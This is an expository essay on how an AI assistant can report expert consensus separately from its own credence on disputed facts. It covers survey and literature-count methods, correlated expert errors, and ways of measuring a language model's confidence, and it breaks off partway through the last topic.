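# Expert Consensus and an AI Assistant's Own Credence on Disputed Facts

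## Expert agreement and credence as two separate quantities

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about disputed facts, for example whether the virus behind COVID-19 passed to humans from animals, or whether a common drug does what doctors prescribe it for. An assistant can report what share of the people who study the question accept a given answer. It can also report how probable that answer is, given the evidence. These two quantities are easy to confuse because both are often expressed as percentages, but they can differ widely.

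An invented case makes the difference concrete. A patient asks an assistant whether a drug that doctors have prescribed for years really prevents strokes. In a survey, 90 per cent of specialists accepted that it does. Since then a group of hospitals has published new patient records, which the specialists have not yet considered. The assistant has read the records and, for the moment, weighs nothing else. It starts from an even prior, meaning that before opening the records it treats "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" as equally probable. After reading them it puts the probability that the drug works at 0.6. It now has four ways to answer:

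1. It reports the state of consensus only: nine in ten specialists accept that the drug prevents strokes.
2. It reports its own credence only: the probability that the drug prevents strokes is 0.6.
3. It gives one blended figure, say 0.8, which mixes the specialists' view with its own reading.
4. It states both separately: nine in ten specialists accept the claim, and the new records, which they have not yet weighed, would by themselves make it 0.6 probable.

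An assistant that answers every disputed question in one of these ways follows a reporting policy. The 0.8 stands for whatever number the assistant's rule for combining the two produces.

The new records weakly support the specialists' view, even though the assistant's 0.6 is lower than the specialists' 90 per cent. An even prior is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2, so the records raised the odds by a factor of 1.5. That factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Any ratio above 1 supports the claim. If the assistant had gone from the same prior to 0.4, the ratio would have been two thirds and the records would have been evidence against the drug.

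### The terms

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 thinks a dry day more likely and may still pack an umbrella. If it does rain, that alone does not show the 0.3 to have been a mistake. Only a long run of such statements allows a check, and what one checks is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, about 80 per cent turn out wet. (Calibration is not the same as being informative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every single day will be well calibrated and of little use to anyone.)

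The confidence an assistant expresses may also differ from the model's internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a way to compare how decisive an answer sounds with how often the model contradicts itself when it answers the same question repeatedly. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0.5 means the model's tone is unrelated to its confidence. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so a stated credence of 0.6 may be only loosely connected to any real credence in the model.

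Expert consensus is the extent to which people qualified on a question accept the same answer. It is a fact about those people, measured by asking them or reading what they publish. An institutional position is what an agency, academy or professional society officially states. Suppose a society of stroke doctors recommended the drug ten years ago and has not revisited the guideline since. Its position is still that the drug works, even if half of its members have stopped prescribing it.

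First-order evidence, such as trials, measurements and records, bears directly on a claim, while higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces the distinction with a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The readings support that conclusion to a degree of 0.99. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where a shortage of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while she still feels lucid, and where pilots get this kind of calculation right only half the time. The gauge readings are first-order evidence about the fuel. The altitude is higher-order evidence because it gives Aisha a reason to distrust her calculation, though it has no bearing on how much fuel she has.

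Expert agreement works in a similar way. If nine in ten specialists accept the drug, their agreement is evidence about how the existing trials look to people competent to judge them, not an additional trial. Many philosophers also treat disagreement with an equally well-informed person as higher-order evidence, since it suggests that one of the two has made an error. The boundary between first-order and higher-order evidence is not sharp, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, an uncontroversial definition is hard to find.

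An assessor's first-order credence is based on the first-order evidence alone. The assistant's 0.6 is a first-order credence. An all-things-considered credence also takes into account what others conclude. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives an example in which the speaker's credence is 0.8 "by my lights" and 0.6 once he accounts for his peers' views. Other writers had drawn the same distinction earlier under other names; the reference entry *Independent impression* matches Lewis's pair to "independent impressions" and "all-things-considered beliefs".

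A person can hold both at once without confusion. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who judges a claim true, learns that most experts disagree and concludes that they are probably right. The claim still seems right to her because she cannot find the flaw in her original reasoning. Not everyone agrees that she should defer to the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think Aisha should stay confident about her fuel whatever her altitude, because her gauges still support the conclusion. Applied to expert disagreement, that view would leave little reason for the two credences to differ, and so little reason to report both.

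Lewis thinks a speaker's first-order credence is usually more helpful in public than their all-things-considered credence, because it lets other people do their own combining. If the assistant tells the patient 0.8, having already counted the specialists, and the patient knows about the survey and adjusts for it again, the specialists are counted twice. This argument fits a group of people pooling their judgements, but it fits less well a patient who is deciding whether to keep taking a pill. She is not pooling judgements and wants the number that takes everything into account. The term "own credence" is therefore ambiguous. An assistant that reports its all-things-considered credence without explaining how it got there has in effect given the blended answer.

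### Why 90 per cent acceptance does not mean a probability of 0.9

Suppose that a specialist "accepts" a claim whenever her credence in it is above 0.5. Here are four imaginary panels of ten:

| Credences on the panel | Share who accept the claim | Average credence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Five at 0.98, five at 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Nine at 0.6, one at 0.05 | 90% | 0.545 |
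| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.4 | 90% | 0.931 |

The panel at 0.7 is unanimous but only modestly confident. The evenly split panel averages 0.5 even though every member is certain. The last two panels would produce the same headline, even though the specialists on one of them are barely past even odds.

If a share *s* of the panel accepts the claim, the average credence can lie anywhere between *s*/2 and (1 + *s*)/2. The average is lowest when everyone who accepts is just above 0.5 and everyone else is at 0, and highest when everyone who accepts is at 1 and everyone else is at 0.5. For 90 per cent acceptance, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.95. The survey in the stroke example counted only acceptances, so it puts only wide limits on the specialists' average credence. Even if that average were known, it would equal the chance that the drug works only if the specialists' credences, taken together,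 were well calibrated.

Real surveys show the same gaps. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked 168 experts, mostly epidemiologists and virologists, how likely it was that COVID-19 had a natural origin in animals. Four out of five put it above 50 per cent. The average answer was 77 per cent and the median was 90, because a minority gave much lower answers. "Eighty per cent of experts", "77 per cent likely" and "90 per cent likely" are all defensible summaries of the same replies, but only the first measures agreement.

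The share of experts who hold a view can badly mislead someone who hears it as a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) report that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of the AI researchers who responded, depending on the wording, saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. If someone carelessly shortens this to "about half", a listener could think the researchers put the chance at about 50 per cent. For one of the wordings, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

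"Accept" can also mean something weaker than "believe". In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they thought best, and more than 1,100 people replied. The largest group, 36 per cent, chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks teach. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that only 24 per cent of respondents thought their own favourite was correct. The others considered it merely adequate, or a useful tool in some circumstances. A physicist can favour an interpretation because it is useful and still have a low credence that it is true.

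An average can also hide how much experts disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. The midpoint, about 10 per cent, describes neither group and would suggest to a newcomer that the field is mildly concerned.

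Some institutions already collect or report the two quantities separately. According to the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*, its standing poll of economists records each panellist's vote and a confidence score from 1 to 10, and publishes the votes both unweighted and weighted by confidence. The weighting helps, but the result is still a share of votes. If nine economists agree with a confidence of 3 and one disagrees with a confidence of 9, the weighted agreement is 27 out of 36, or 75 per cent, but none of them has said that the claim is 75 per cent likely.

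The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, goes further by rating evidence and agreement separately. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. A finding can have high agreement but limited evidence, which is roughly the situation of the panel where everyone is at 0.7. Report authors draw on both ratings to assign a level of confidence, which they express in words and which readers should not interpret as a probability. Probabilities have a separate scale, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent. Report authors also may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. An assistant's even prior can cause the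 same confusion, since 0.5 can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is no evidence.

We also cannot infer expert disagreement from a model's own uncertainty. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found that one content-moderation model's confidence had almost no correlation with how much human raters disagreed. However, the raters were judging whether comments were toxic, which is hardly a factual question for experts.

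### What a listener takes each answer to mean

The choice of policy matters for honesty because an accurate answer can still leave someone with a false belief. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, asks for calibrated uncertainty even where official bodies take another position, and it counts technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the ways to deceive. It also lets the assistant keep an opinion to itself, so giving only the consensus is not in itself dishonest. But a patient who hears "nine in ten specialists accept it" may take away a probability of 0.9, or assume that the assistant has checked the evidence and agrees. It would be deceptive for the assistant merely to repeat an agency's statement and let it pass as its own assessment of the evidence. A patient who hears only "0.6" may conclude that specialists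 are lukewarm about the drug, and stop taking it. If she hears only a blended 0.8, she cannot tell how much of it comes from the specialists' agreement and how much from the evidence, so she cannot correct the figure if the specialists later read the records and change their minds. Stating both figures gives her the most information, but she may still take the 0.6 as disagreement with the specialists and average the two to get 0.75, treating weak evidence for the drug as a reason to doubt it.

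## How expert agreement is measured and how much it proves

The patient's "nine in ten specialists" came from a survey. Researchers also convene panels to assess a field, collect the statements of professional bodies, and count papers, which some now use language models to read. These methods can give different figures for the same field at the same time. How much any of these figures proves depends mostly on whether the experts reached their views independently, which can't be determined from the figure alone.

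### Surveys

A survey of experts counts their answers to a specific question. The result can change depending on who is asked, who replies and how the question is worded.

The Clark Center's poll collects votes and confidence scores from a small, hand-picked group of economists. The center regularly polls over 80 economists across its American and European panels, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel*. Since September 2022, its statements have used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", each with a fixed meaning. This removes one source of confusion, but others remain, such as statements that combine two claims. One 2026 statement was that removing the cap on earnings subject to Social Security payroll taxes would both improve the program's finances and make the program more progressive. An economist who accepts only one of these claims has no accurate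 way to vote.

The confidence scores can be hard to read too. The Clark Center's *Bengt Holmstrom* page shows that the Nobel laureate agreed, with a confidence of 3, that cancelling most American foreign aid programs would not measurably change growth in the recipient countries. The median vote was "uncertain", and the median confidence was 5. A 5 beside "uncertain" could mean that a panelist is fairly sure the evidence is inconclusive, or that she has not thought much about the question.

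Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the American panel's answers to its first 80 questions and found that only 6 per cent of answers contradicted the consensus. They defined consensus generously. On whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 per cent in 2012, 54 per cent of panelists disagreed and 41 per cent were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because no one agreed with the statement. When they counted every answer that differed from a question's most common one, including "uncertain" answers, the share rose to 30 per cent.

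They also found that economists were more confident when the research literature was large and when the question fell in their own field, both of which should matter. But confidence also varied with traits that perhaps should not matter. Men were more confident than women, and people who had worked in Washington were more confident than people who had not. Other things equal, panelists with a doctorate from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with one from Berkeley. The average rating was 6.1, so weighting votes by confidence gives a Chicago graduate roughly a quarter of an average vote more than a Berkeley graduate, though nothing in the data shows that Chicago graduates are right more often.

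*An Amazing Consensus among Economists* criticises Gordon and Dahl for presenting agreement among 41 selected economists as agreement among economists in general. It cites a wider survey in which 49.3 per cent of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. Both findings can be correct, because the panel drew its members equally from seven leading departments and so measures agreement among economists at the top of the profession. One remedy is to report groups separately. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey that asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, elite forecasters and the general public the same questions about AI's economic effects.

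*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) reports a large survey of scientists. In June 2023, philosophers and social scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, nearly always colleagues at their own institution. The researchers asked them to rate a one-sentence statement that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. The survey took about ten seconds. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2 per cent agreed.

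The team chose that sentence because hardly any scientist seriously doubts it, and they wanted to see how much agreement their survey would record on a settled question. About 93 per cent of respondents agreed. Some of the rest may have picked "neutral" to avoid answering, and others may hold that science never puts anything beyond doubt. One explained that a virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. If another claim scored 93 per cent by the same method, Vickers and colleagues would treat that as a solid consensus. Someone who compared it with a 97 per cent score from a different method would wrongly conclude that the experts were less united.

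Wording can change the figure much more than that. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78 per cent agreed. The team suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" reads awkwardly in Spanish, and that scientists who received the question from a philosopher took it as a test of philosophical subtlety. Six months later they asked CONICET scientists whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of 143 said yes.

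The result also depends on who replies. Agreement was 95.2 per cent after the first 4,505 replies, which means that only about 89 per cent of the remaining 2,302 agreed. People who needed a reminder were more sceptical. About 34 per cent of the invited scientists replied, which is a good rate for this kind of work (the rate for the COVID-19 origins survey of 168 experts was about 15 per cent). True agreement could range from 32 per cent, if every scientist who didn't reply disagreed, to 98 per cent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone cannot rule them out.

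The same replies can produce four defensible percentages, because an analyst can drop the neutral answers or keep them, and can give "strongly agree" double weight or not. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against asking whether scientists have reached, say, 95 per cent agreement, and prefer comparisons with a baseline. Linköping University (2025), one of the participants, reported that the network had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers but was still looking for permanent funding. For most disputed questions, an assistant will find no survey of this kind to cite.

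### Counting papers

A literature count measures what papers state. Unlike a survey, it isn't affected by people failing to respond, because every paper in the sample is available to read. But many papers never mention the claim at issue, and whoever does the counting has to decide how to count them.

The best-known example is Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on whether humans are causing global warming:

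| Position in the abstract | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|
| No position | 66.4% |
| Endorses human-caused warming | 32.6% |
| Rejects it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 0.3% |

About a third of the abstracts took a position on the claim, and 97 per cent of those endorsed it. Many people who repeat this famous figure say instead that 97 per cent of all papers, or of scientists, endorse the claim.

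An author who studies coral or crop yields has little reason to restate the cause of warming in a short abstract, and authors in a settled field have even less. Critics who sometimes treat the two thirds of papers that state no position as withholding support are therefore misreading them. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers in full, the share with no position fell to 35.5 per cent, and 97.2 per cent of the rest endorsed the claim. Much of the difference therefore came from the brevity of abstracts, though it would still be wrong to count every paper that states no position as support.

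A count published eight years later, in 2021, treated papers that take no position differently. Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 from more than 88,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found four with sceptical abstracts. They reported a consensus above 99 per cent as a share of all publications, including those that take no position. By the same method, 99.3 per cent of the abstracts in the older study would count as not rejecting the claim. Because the headline figures of 97 and 99 per cent were calculated differently, the gap between them does not measure how far opinion moved. Both counts show that explicit rejection is very rare in the published literature.

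A literature count also needs a precise claim. "Humans are causing global warming" is weaker than "humans have caused most of it". Members of Cook's team explain at Skeptical Science that they deliberately didn't limit their count to definitions that put a number on the human share, because the public was unsure even about the weaker claim. They kept separate categories for abstracts that did quantify it. An assistant that cites the 97 per cent figure in support of the stronger claim is using a number that measures agreement with the weaker one.

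Finally, this method counts papers rather than scientists. A scientist with thirty papers in the sample counts thirty times, and one who has doubts but publishes nothing about them does not count at all. Papers also stay in the record after their authors change their minds. If journal editors are reluctant to publish dissent, the count will overstate agreement among scientists.

### Assessments and official statements

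In a formal assessment, a panel of experts reads the literature and agrees on a text. This avoids some problems of counting, because the panel can give strong studies more weight than weak ones. But readers cannot tell from the panel's joint judgement how many members hold each view. "Agreement" can also mean something other than agreement among experts. In its account of scientific confidence, the Environmental Law Institute's *In Defense of Reality* uses the word for agreement among different lines of evidence. If ice cores and thermometers support the same conclusion, that is first-order evidence, not a count of scientists. An assistant that restates an assessment's "high agreement" as "most experts agree" may be reporting something that nobody measured.

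Panels also have reasons to look more united than they are. In *Masking disagreement among experts*, the philosopher John Beatty examines a group of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s to advise on how much radiation people could safely receive. The geneticists disagreed, and they worried that they would lose authority with the public and the government if their disagreement showed. Beatty shows how this worry shaped their choice between presenting an agreed position and reporting accurately how far apart they were. People who sign a joint text they don't fully believe aren't necessarily lying, because signing can mean only that they accept it as the group's recommendation. But someone who reads such a text as a measurement of what the members believe will overestimate their agreement.

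The official statement of an academy or medical society is even weaker evidence of what individual experts think. A board or committee usually writes it, and most members may not have voted on it. Counting such statements can also exaggerate how many groups have assessed the evidence. If twenty societies endorse a treatment and all of them cite the same guideline, the list contains one assessment of the trials and nineteen decisions to trust it. Those decisions have some value, since a society could have read the guideline and rejected it, but they aren't independent assessments of the trials.

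Opponents of a consensus often respond with petitions of their own, but a list of dissenters means little without the size of the group it came from. Vickers and colleagues estimate that the world has at least 10 million scientists by the loose definitions such petitions use, so a thousand signatures are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. They add that 500 dissenting specialists in the question could be significant, depending on how many specialists there are.

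### Language models that read the papers

Language models can read far more papers than any team of people could, and can rate each one on a finer scale than "endorses" or "rejects". In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used one to rate papers on why some materials conduct electricity with no resistance at temperatures far higher than the standard theory allows, a question without a consensus. They began with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,900. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by 25 examples that experts had labelled.

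Only 5,446 papers received any score above zero. About 70 per cent took no position, close to the two thirds in the climate count, although many of these may have had nothing to do with mechanisms. The papers that took a position supported 1.8 mechanisms on average, so their scores do not divide physicists into separate groups by mechanism. The results matched what specialists would expect in several ways. For example, support for the standard explanation, in which crystal vibrations pair up electrons, dominated the early decades and then lost ground to rivals after new materials were discovered in the late 1980s.

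The team also weighted the papers, multiplying each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that shrinks with the age of its techniques, at a rate of 5 per cent a year. A technique from 1986 gets about 14 per cent of the weight of one from 2026. With these weights, support shifted away from the standard explanation even for superconductors made of a single element. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reveal emerging reinterpretations, but the weights alone could also produce the shift, without any physicist having changed her mind. Citations are an odd measure of support because people also cite papers to criticise them, and the team acknowledges that its method cannot tell the difference.

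To test the scores, the team took 50 papers and varied the instructions, the phrasing of the abstracts, the randomness of the output and the model. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same. Changing the model made the biggest difference, and all five models came from OpenAI. These tests show that the procedure is fairly stable, but not that it recovers what physicists think. A comparison with a survey of physicists would help most in answering the title's question, but the main text doesn't report one.

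*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, did compare models with people, on a much smaller scale. It used 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. The evidence on this conflicts. Three experts from a group of seven assessed each paper with a long questionnaire, and so did four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then added each model in turn as a fourth expert and checked whether agreement fell.

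It did not fall with the two GPT models, but it did with the two Gemini models, mainly because they were too lenient. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. A consensus extracted with either of them would have looked stronger than the papers warrant. One evaluator had found 13 contradictions within the papers. No model, GPT or Gemini, found more than one of them when it read the full texts, though GPT-5 found 12 when given only the relevant passages. Newer models may do better, but a model that misses contradictions in long documents will tend to overrate weak papers.

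The same study shows that expert agreement is hard to measure even among three people. On the multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three experts gave the same answer 92 per cent of the time, but if they had chosen at random among the three options, at least two would have matched 78 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, was only 0.34. The researchers argue that alpha is too sensitive to a single different answer in so small a group, and they designed their own measures. The claim that GPT-5 matches the experts depends on those measures.

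They also found that the four models agreed with one another more than the experts did. When four models read the literature and agree, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people. How much weaker depends on how much the models share the same mistakes, a problem that also arises with human experts.

### How much evidence agreement provides

Suppose each specialist judges questions like the patient's correctly 70 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The chance that a given specialist accepts that the drug works is then 0.7 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. Her acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, or about 2.3, and her rejection has the inverse ratio, 3/7.

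When specialists err independently, their ratios multiply. Nine acceptances and one rejection give (7/3)⁹ × (3/7), which is (7/3)⁸, or about 880, far more than the 1.5 from the new hospital records. From an even prior, that raises the probability that the drug works to 99.9 per cent, compared with the 90 per cent a listener might infer from "nine in ten". From a prior of 1 in 100, it raises the probability to about 90 per cent.

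The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic form of this reasoning in 1785. His jury theorem states that if each member of a group is independently right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right 92 per cent of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 more than 99.99 per cent. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40 per cent each, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time.

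Under this formula only the margin matters, so a vote of 54 to 46 provides exactly as much evidence as a vote of 9 to 1. A vote of 90 to 10 gives a ratio of about 10²⁹, which is implausibly large for a survey of a hundred people. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the hundred people err independently is wrong.

At the opposite extreme, all ten specialists take their view from one review article, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and one of them misreads it. The nine acceptances then count as only one piece of evidence, the article's conclusion, and the ratio is 7/3, or 2.3, instead of 880. If the lone dissenter had studied the trials herself while the other nine relied on the article, her view would exactly cancel theirs. Something similar happens when each person follows those who spoke earlier, which economists call an information cascade.

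The COVID-19 survey probably contains a lot of this reliance. Among physicists, 93.5 per cent agreed that a virus causes the disease, almost the same rate as everyone else, though few of them can have examined the virology. They were presumably right to trust the virologists, but surveying another thousand physicists would add few examinations of the virus.

### Shared errors

Real experts lie between the two extremes, because they share some training, data and assumptions but also do some work of their own. In the simplest model, each expert gives a numerical estimate, all the errors are equally large on average, and any two experts' errors have the same correlation *r*. At *r* = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 everyone makes the same error.

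If one expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent experts has an error variance of *v*/*n*. With correlation *r* it is (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). One can then ask how many independent experts would do equally well, and the answer is the effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts, the effective number is about 2 at *r* = 0.5 and about 9 at *r* = 0.1. It never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group. The 6,807 scientists in the COVID-19 survey would count as about 10 independent experts at *r* = 0.1 and about 99 at *r* = 0.01. Once a survey has reached a few dozen people, finding experts with different training or data usually helps more than just finding more experts.

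The formula applies to averages of estimates. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, and one cannot simply put the effective number into the exponent of the earlier calculation. The larger problem is that *r* is usually unknown. Two experts who always agree may share a mistake, or may both be right. Telling these cases apart requires a record of questions whose answers later became clear, and few fields keep one. Such a record, or a study of how often accepted findings are later reversed, could also replace the assumed 70 per cent with a measured figure.

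Gordon and Dahl compared every pair of economists on the panel to see whether those with a shared background gave similar answers. Economists from the same university or doctoral program agreed no more than other pairs did, which counts against the popular view that economics is split into rival schools. Those who shared a field did agree more, as did those who had worked in Washington for the same political party. The correlation within a field doesn't show whether experts agree because they know the same facts or because they absorbed the same errors.

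### When agreement reflects knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller approaches the problem by asking what best explains a consensus. Experts may agree because they know the answer, but they may also share a bias or have a common opponent to resist. Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when three conditions hold:

- **Social calibration.** The experts use the same evidential standards and mean the same things by their terms, so their agreement is real and not merely verbal.
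- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** The consensus appears to be supported by several kinds of evidence from different methods, so an error in one method would not explain the whole agreement.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer, politics and so on, so a shared interest or prejudice is a less likely explanation.

The first condition explains why the survey in Argentina went wrong. Scientists there seem to have understood "beyond reasonable doubt" differently from their colleagues elsewhere, so the 78 per cent reflected a difference in standards, not in beliefs about the virus. The other two conditions concern shared error, although Miller does not state them as a formula. Using evidence from different methods reduces correlated errors from instruments, and diversity among the scientists reduces those from people. Vickers and colleagues mention that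 from the 1930s to the 1950s, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while geologists in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of only the first group would have found a strong consensus with little national diversity behind it.

An assistant can only partly check Miller's conditions. It can often establish that a claim rests on trials, laboratory work and population studies, and sometimes that the claim's supporters work in many countries. It will rarely know whether those supporters share a source of funding or a statistical habit that could affect their conclusions. Even when a consensus meets the conditions, knowledge is a likely explanation for it but not a guaranteed one.

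Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Lachlan Gunn and colleagues examined cases such as a police line-up in which every witness picks the same suspect. Witnesses often make mistakes, so a few should pick someone else even if the suspect is guilty. When none of them does, it is more likely that the line-up is flawed, for instance because the suspect stands out for an irrelevant reason. Beyond a certain point, each additional identification makes guilt less probable.

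The same thing can happen with the specialists. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault, such as a corrupted dataset, makes every specialist accept the drug whether or not it works. Otherwise they are independent and right 70 per cent of the time, as before. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous verdict then changes with the size of the group:

| Specialists, all accepting | Ratio if a shared fault is impossible | Ratio with a 1% chance of a shared fault |
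|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 69 | 14 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 23 million | 1.1 |

Twenty unanimous specialists provide almost no evidence here, because twenty fallible people would almost never agree by honest means, so the fault is by far the likeliest explanation. Nine against one would still give a ratio of 880, since this particular fault cannot produce a dissenter. (A fault that swayed most specialists but not all would weaken that result too.)

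This effect depends on the question being hard enough that competent people should sometimes get it wrong, so it is no reason to distrust every unanimous field. If each specialist were right 99.9 per cent of the time, ten unanimous acceptances would have a ratio of about 99, close to the maximum of 100 set by a 1 per cent risk of a fault. It is not suspicious that 142 of 143 Argentine scientists accept that a virus causes COVID-19, because the question is easy for them. Unanimity deserves more scrutiny when the data are noisy and the methods crude, and when experts would suffer for disagreeing.

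The calculations so far treat experts as witnesses who each report once. Many defenders of scientific consensus think this misses the main reason to trust that consensus. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, has long argued that the objectivity of science comes from criticism within a community. On that view, a claim that most specialists accept has usually survived years of attempts to refute it by people who would have gained a reputation by succeeding. That survival is further evidence for the claim, which a count of experts does not include.

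Surviving attempts at refutation can be strong evidence for a claim. Suppose that a serious attempt would expose a false claim half the time, and would wrongly appear to refute a true one 5 per cent of the time. Surviving one attempt then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, in the claim's favour, and surviving five independent attempts gives about 25. Five laboratories could make those attempts, while a thousand specialists who accepted the claim without testing it might add almost nothing. According to this reply, then, experts do depend on one another, but the evidence comes from the testing that the field as a whole has done.

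Surviving attempts at refutation supports a claim only if the attempts took place and could have succeeded. If nobody can obtain the data, or if critics lose their funding, an attempt might expose a false claim only one time in twenty. Surviving it would then be no evidence for the claim, since a true claim fails just as often. Gordon and Dahl found modest evidence that economists are rewarded for criticism. Two young economists were more likely to disagree with each other than two economists of different generations, and the researchers suggest that some young economists respond to the professional reward for challenging accepted ideas. For the stroke drug, it therefore matters whether anyone has run a large trial that could have shown it to be useless, and whether the journals would have published the result.

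## Whether a language model has a judgement of its own to report

When the assistant in the stroke example put the probability that the drug works at 0.6, it was supposed to be reporting its own reading of the hospital records. This assumes that the language model behind the assistant has something like a credence, and that the credence comes from the records rather than from what people have already written about the drug. Researchers dispute the first assumption, and the second is very hard to test.

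A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. This training doesn't require the model to keep a list of claims with a probability for each, so anyone who wants to know its credence in a claim has to infer it.

### Four ways to measure a model's credence

Before a model produces a word, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. One can therefore ask it whether the drug prevents strokes and look up the probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain the difficulties with this method. The model could also agree by answering "sure" or "absolutely", so one has to add those probabilities. Some probability goes to irrelevant words, so one then has to divide the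 total for "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together. It is also unclear how to count words like "probably". Suppose the model gives 0.42 to "yes" and its synonyms, 0.28 to "no" and its synonyms, 0.20 to "probably" and 0.10 to everything else. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives 0.42/0.70, or 0.6. Counting "probably" as a "yes" gives 0.62/0.90, or about 0.69, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either figure. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the probabilities.

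A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage. This is the only measure most users will ever see, but the model generates the percentage as text, so it may answer 60 one time and 75 the next. A model could also produce well-calibrated percentages just by imitating well-calibrated people. Those percentages would be useful, but they would not be reports of the model's own confidence.

Training can also produce expressions of uncertainty directly. The forum post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* compares models' answers when asked whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 said it did not know, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they were not. All three have presumably learned from much of the same writing about consciousness, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. The post also quotes Anthropic's documentation for a later model, Claude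 Mythos. That documentation attributes such hedging largely to training data about the model's character and describes it as "overly performative" in some cases.

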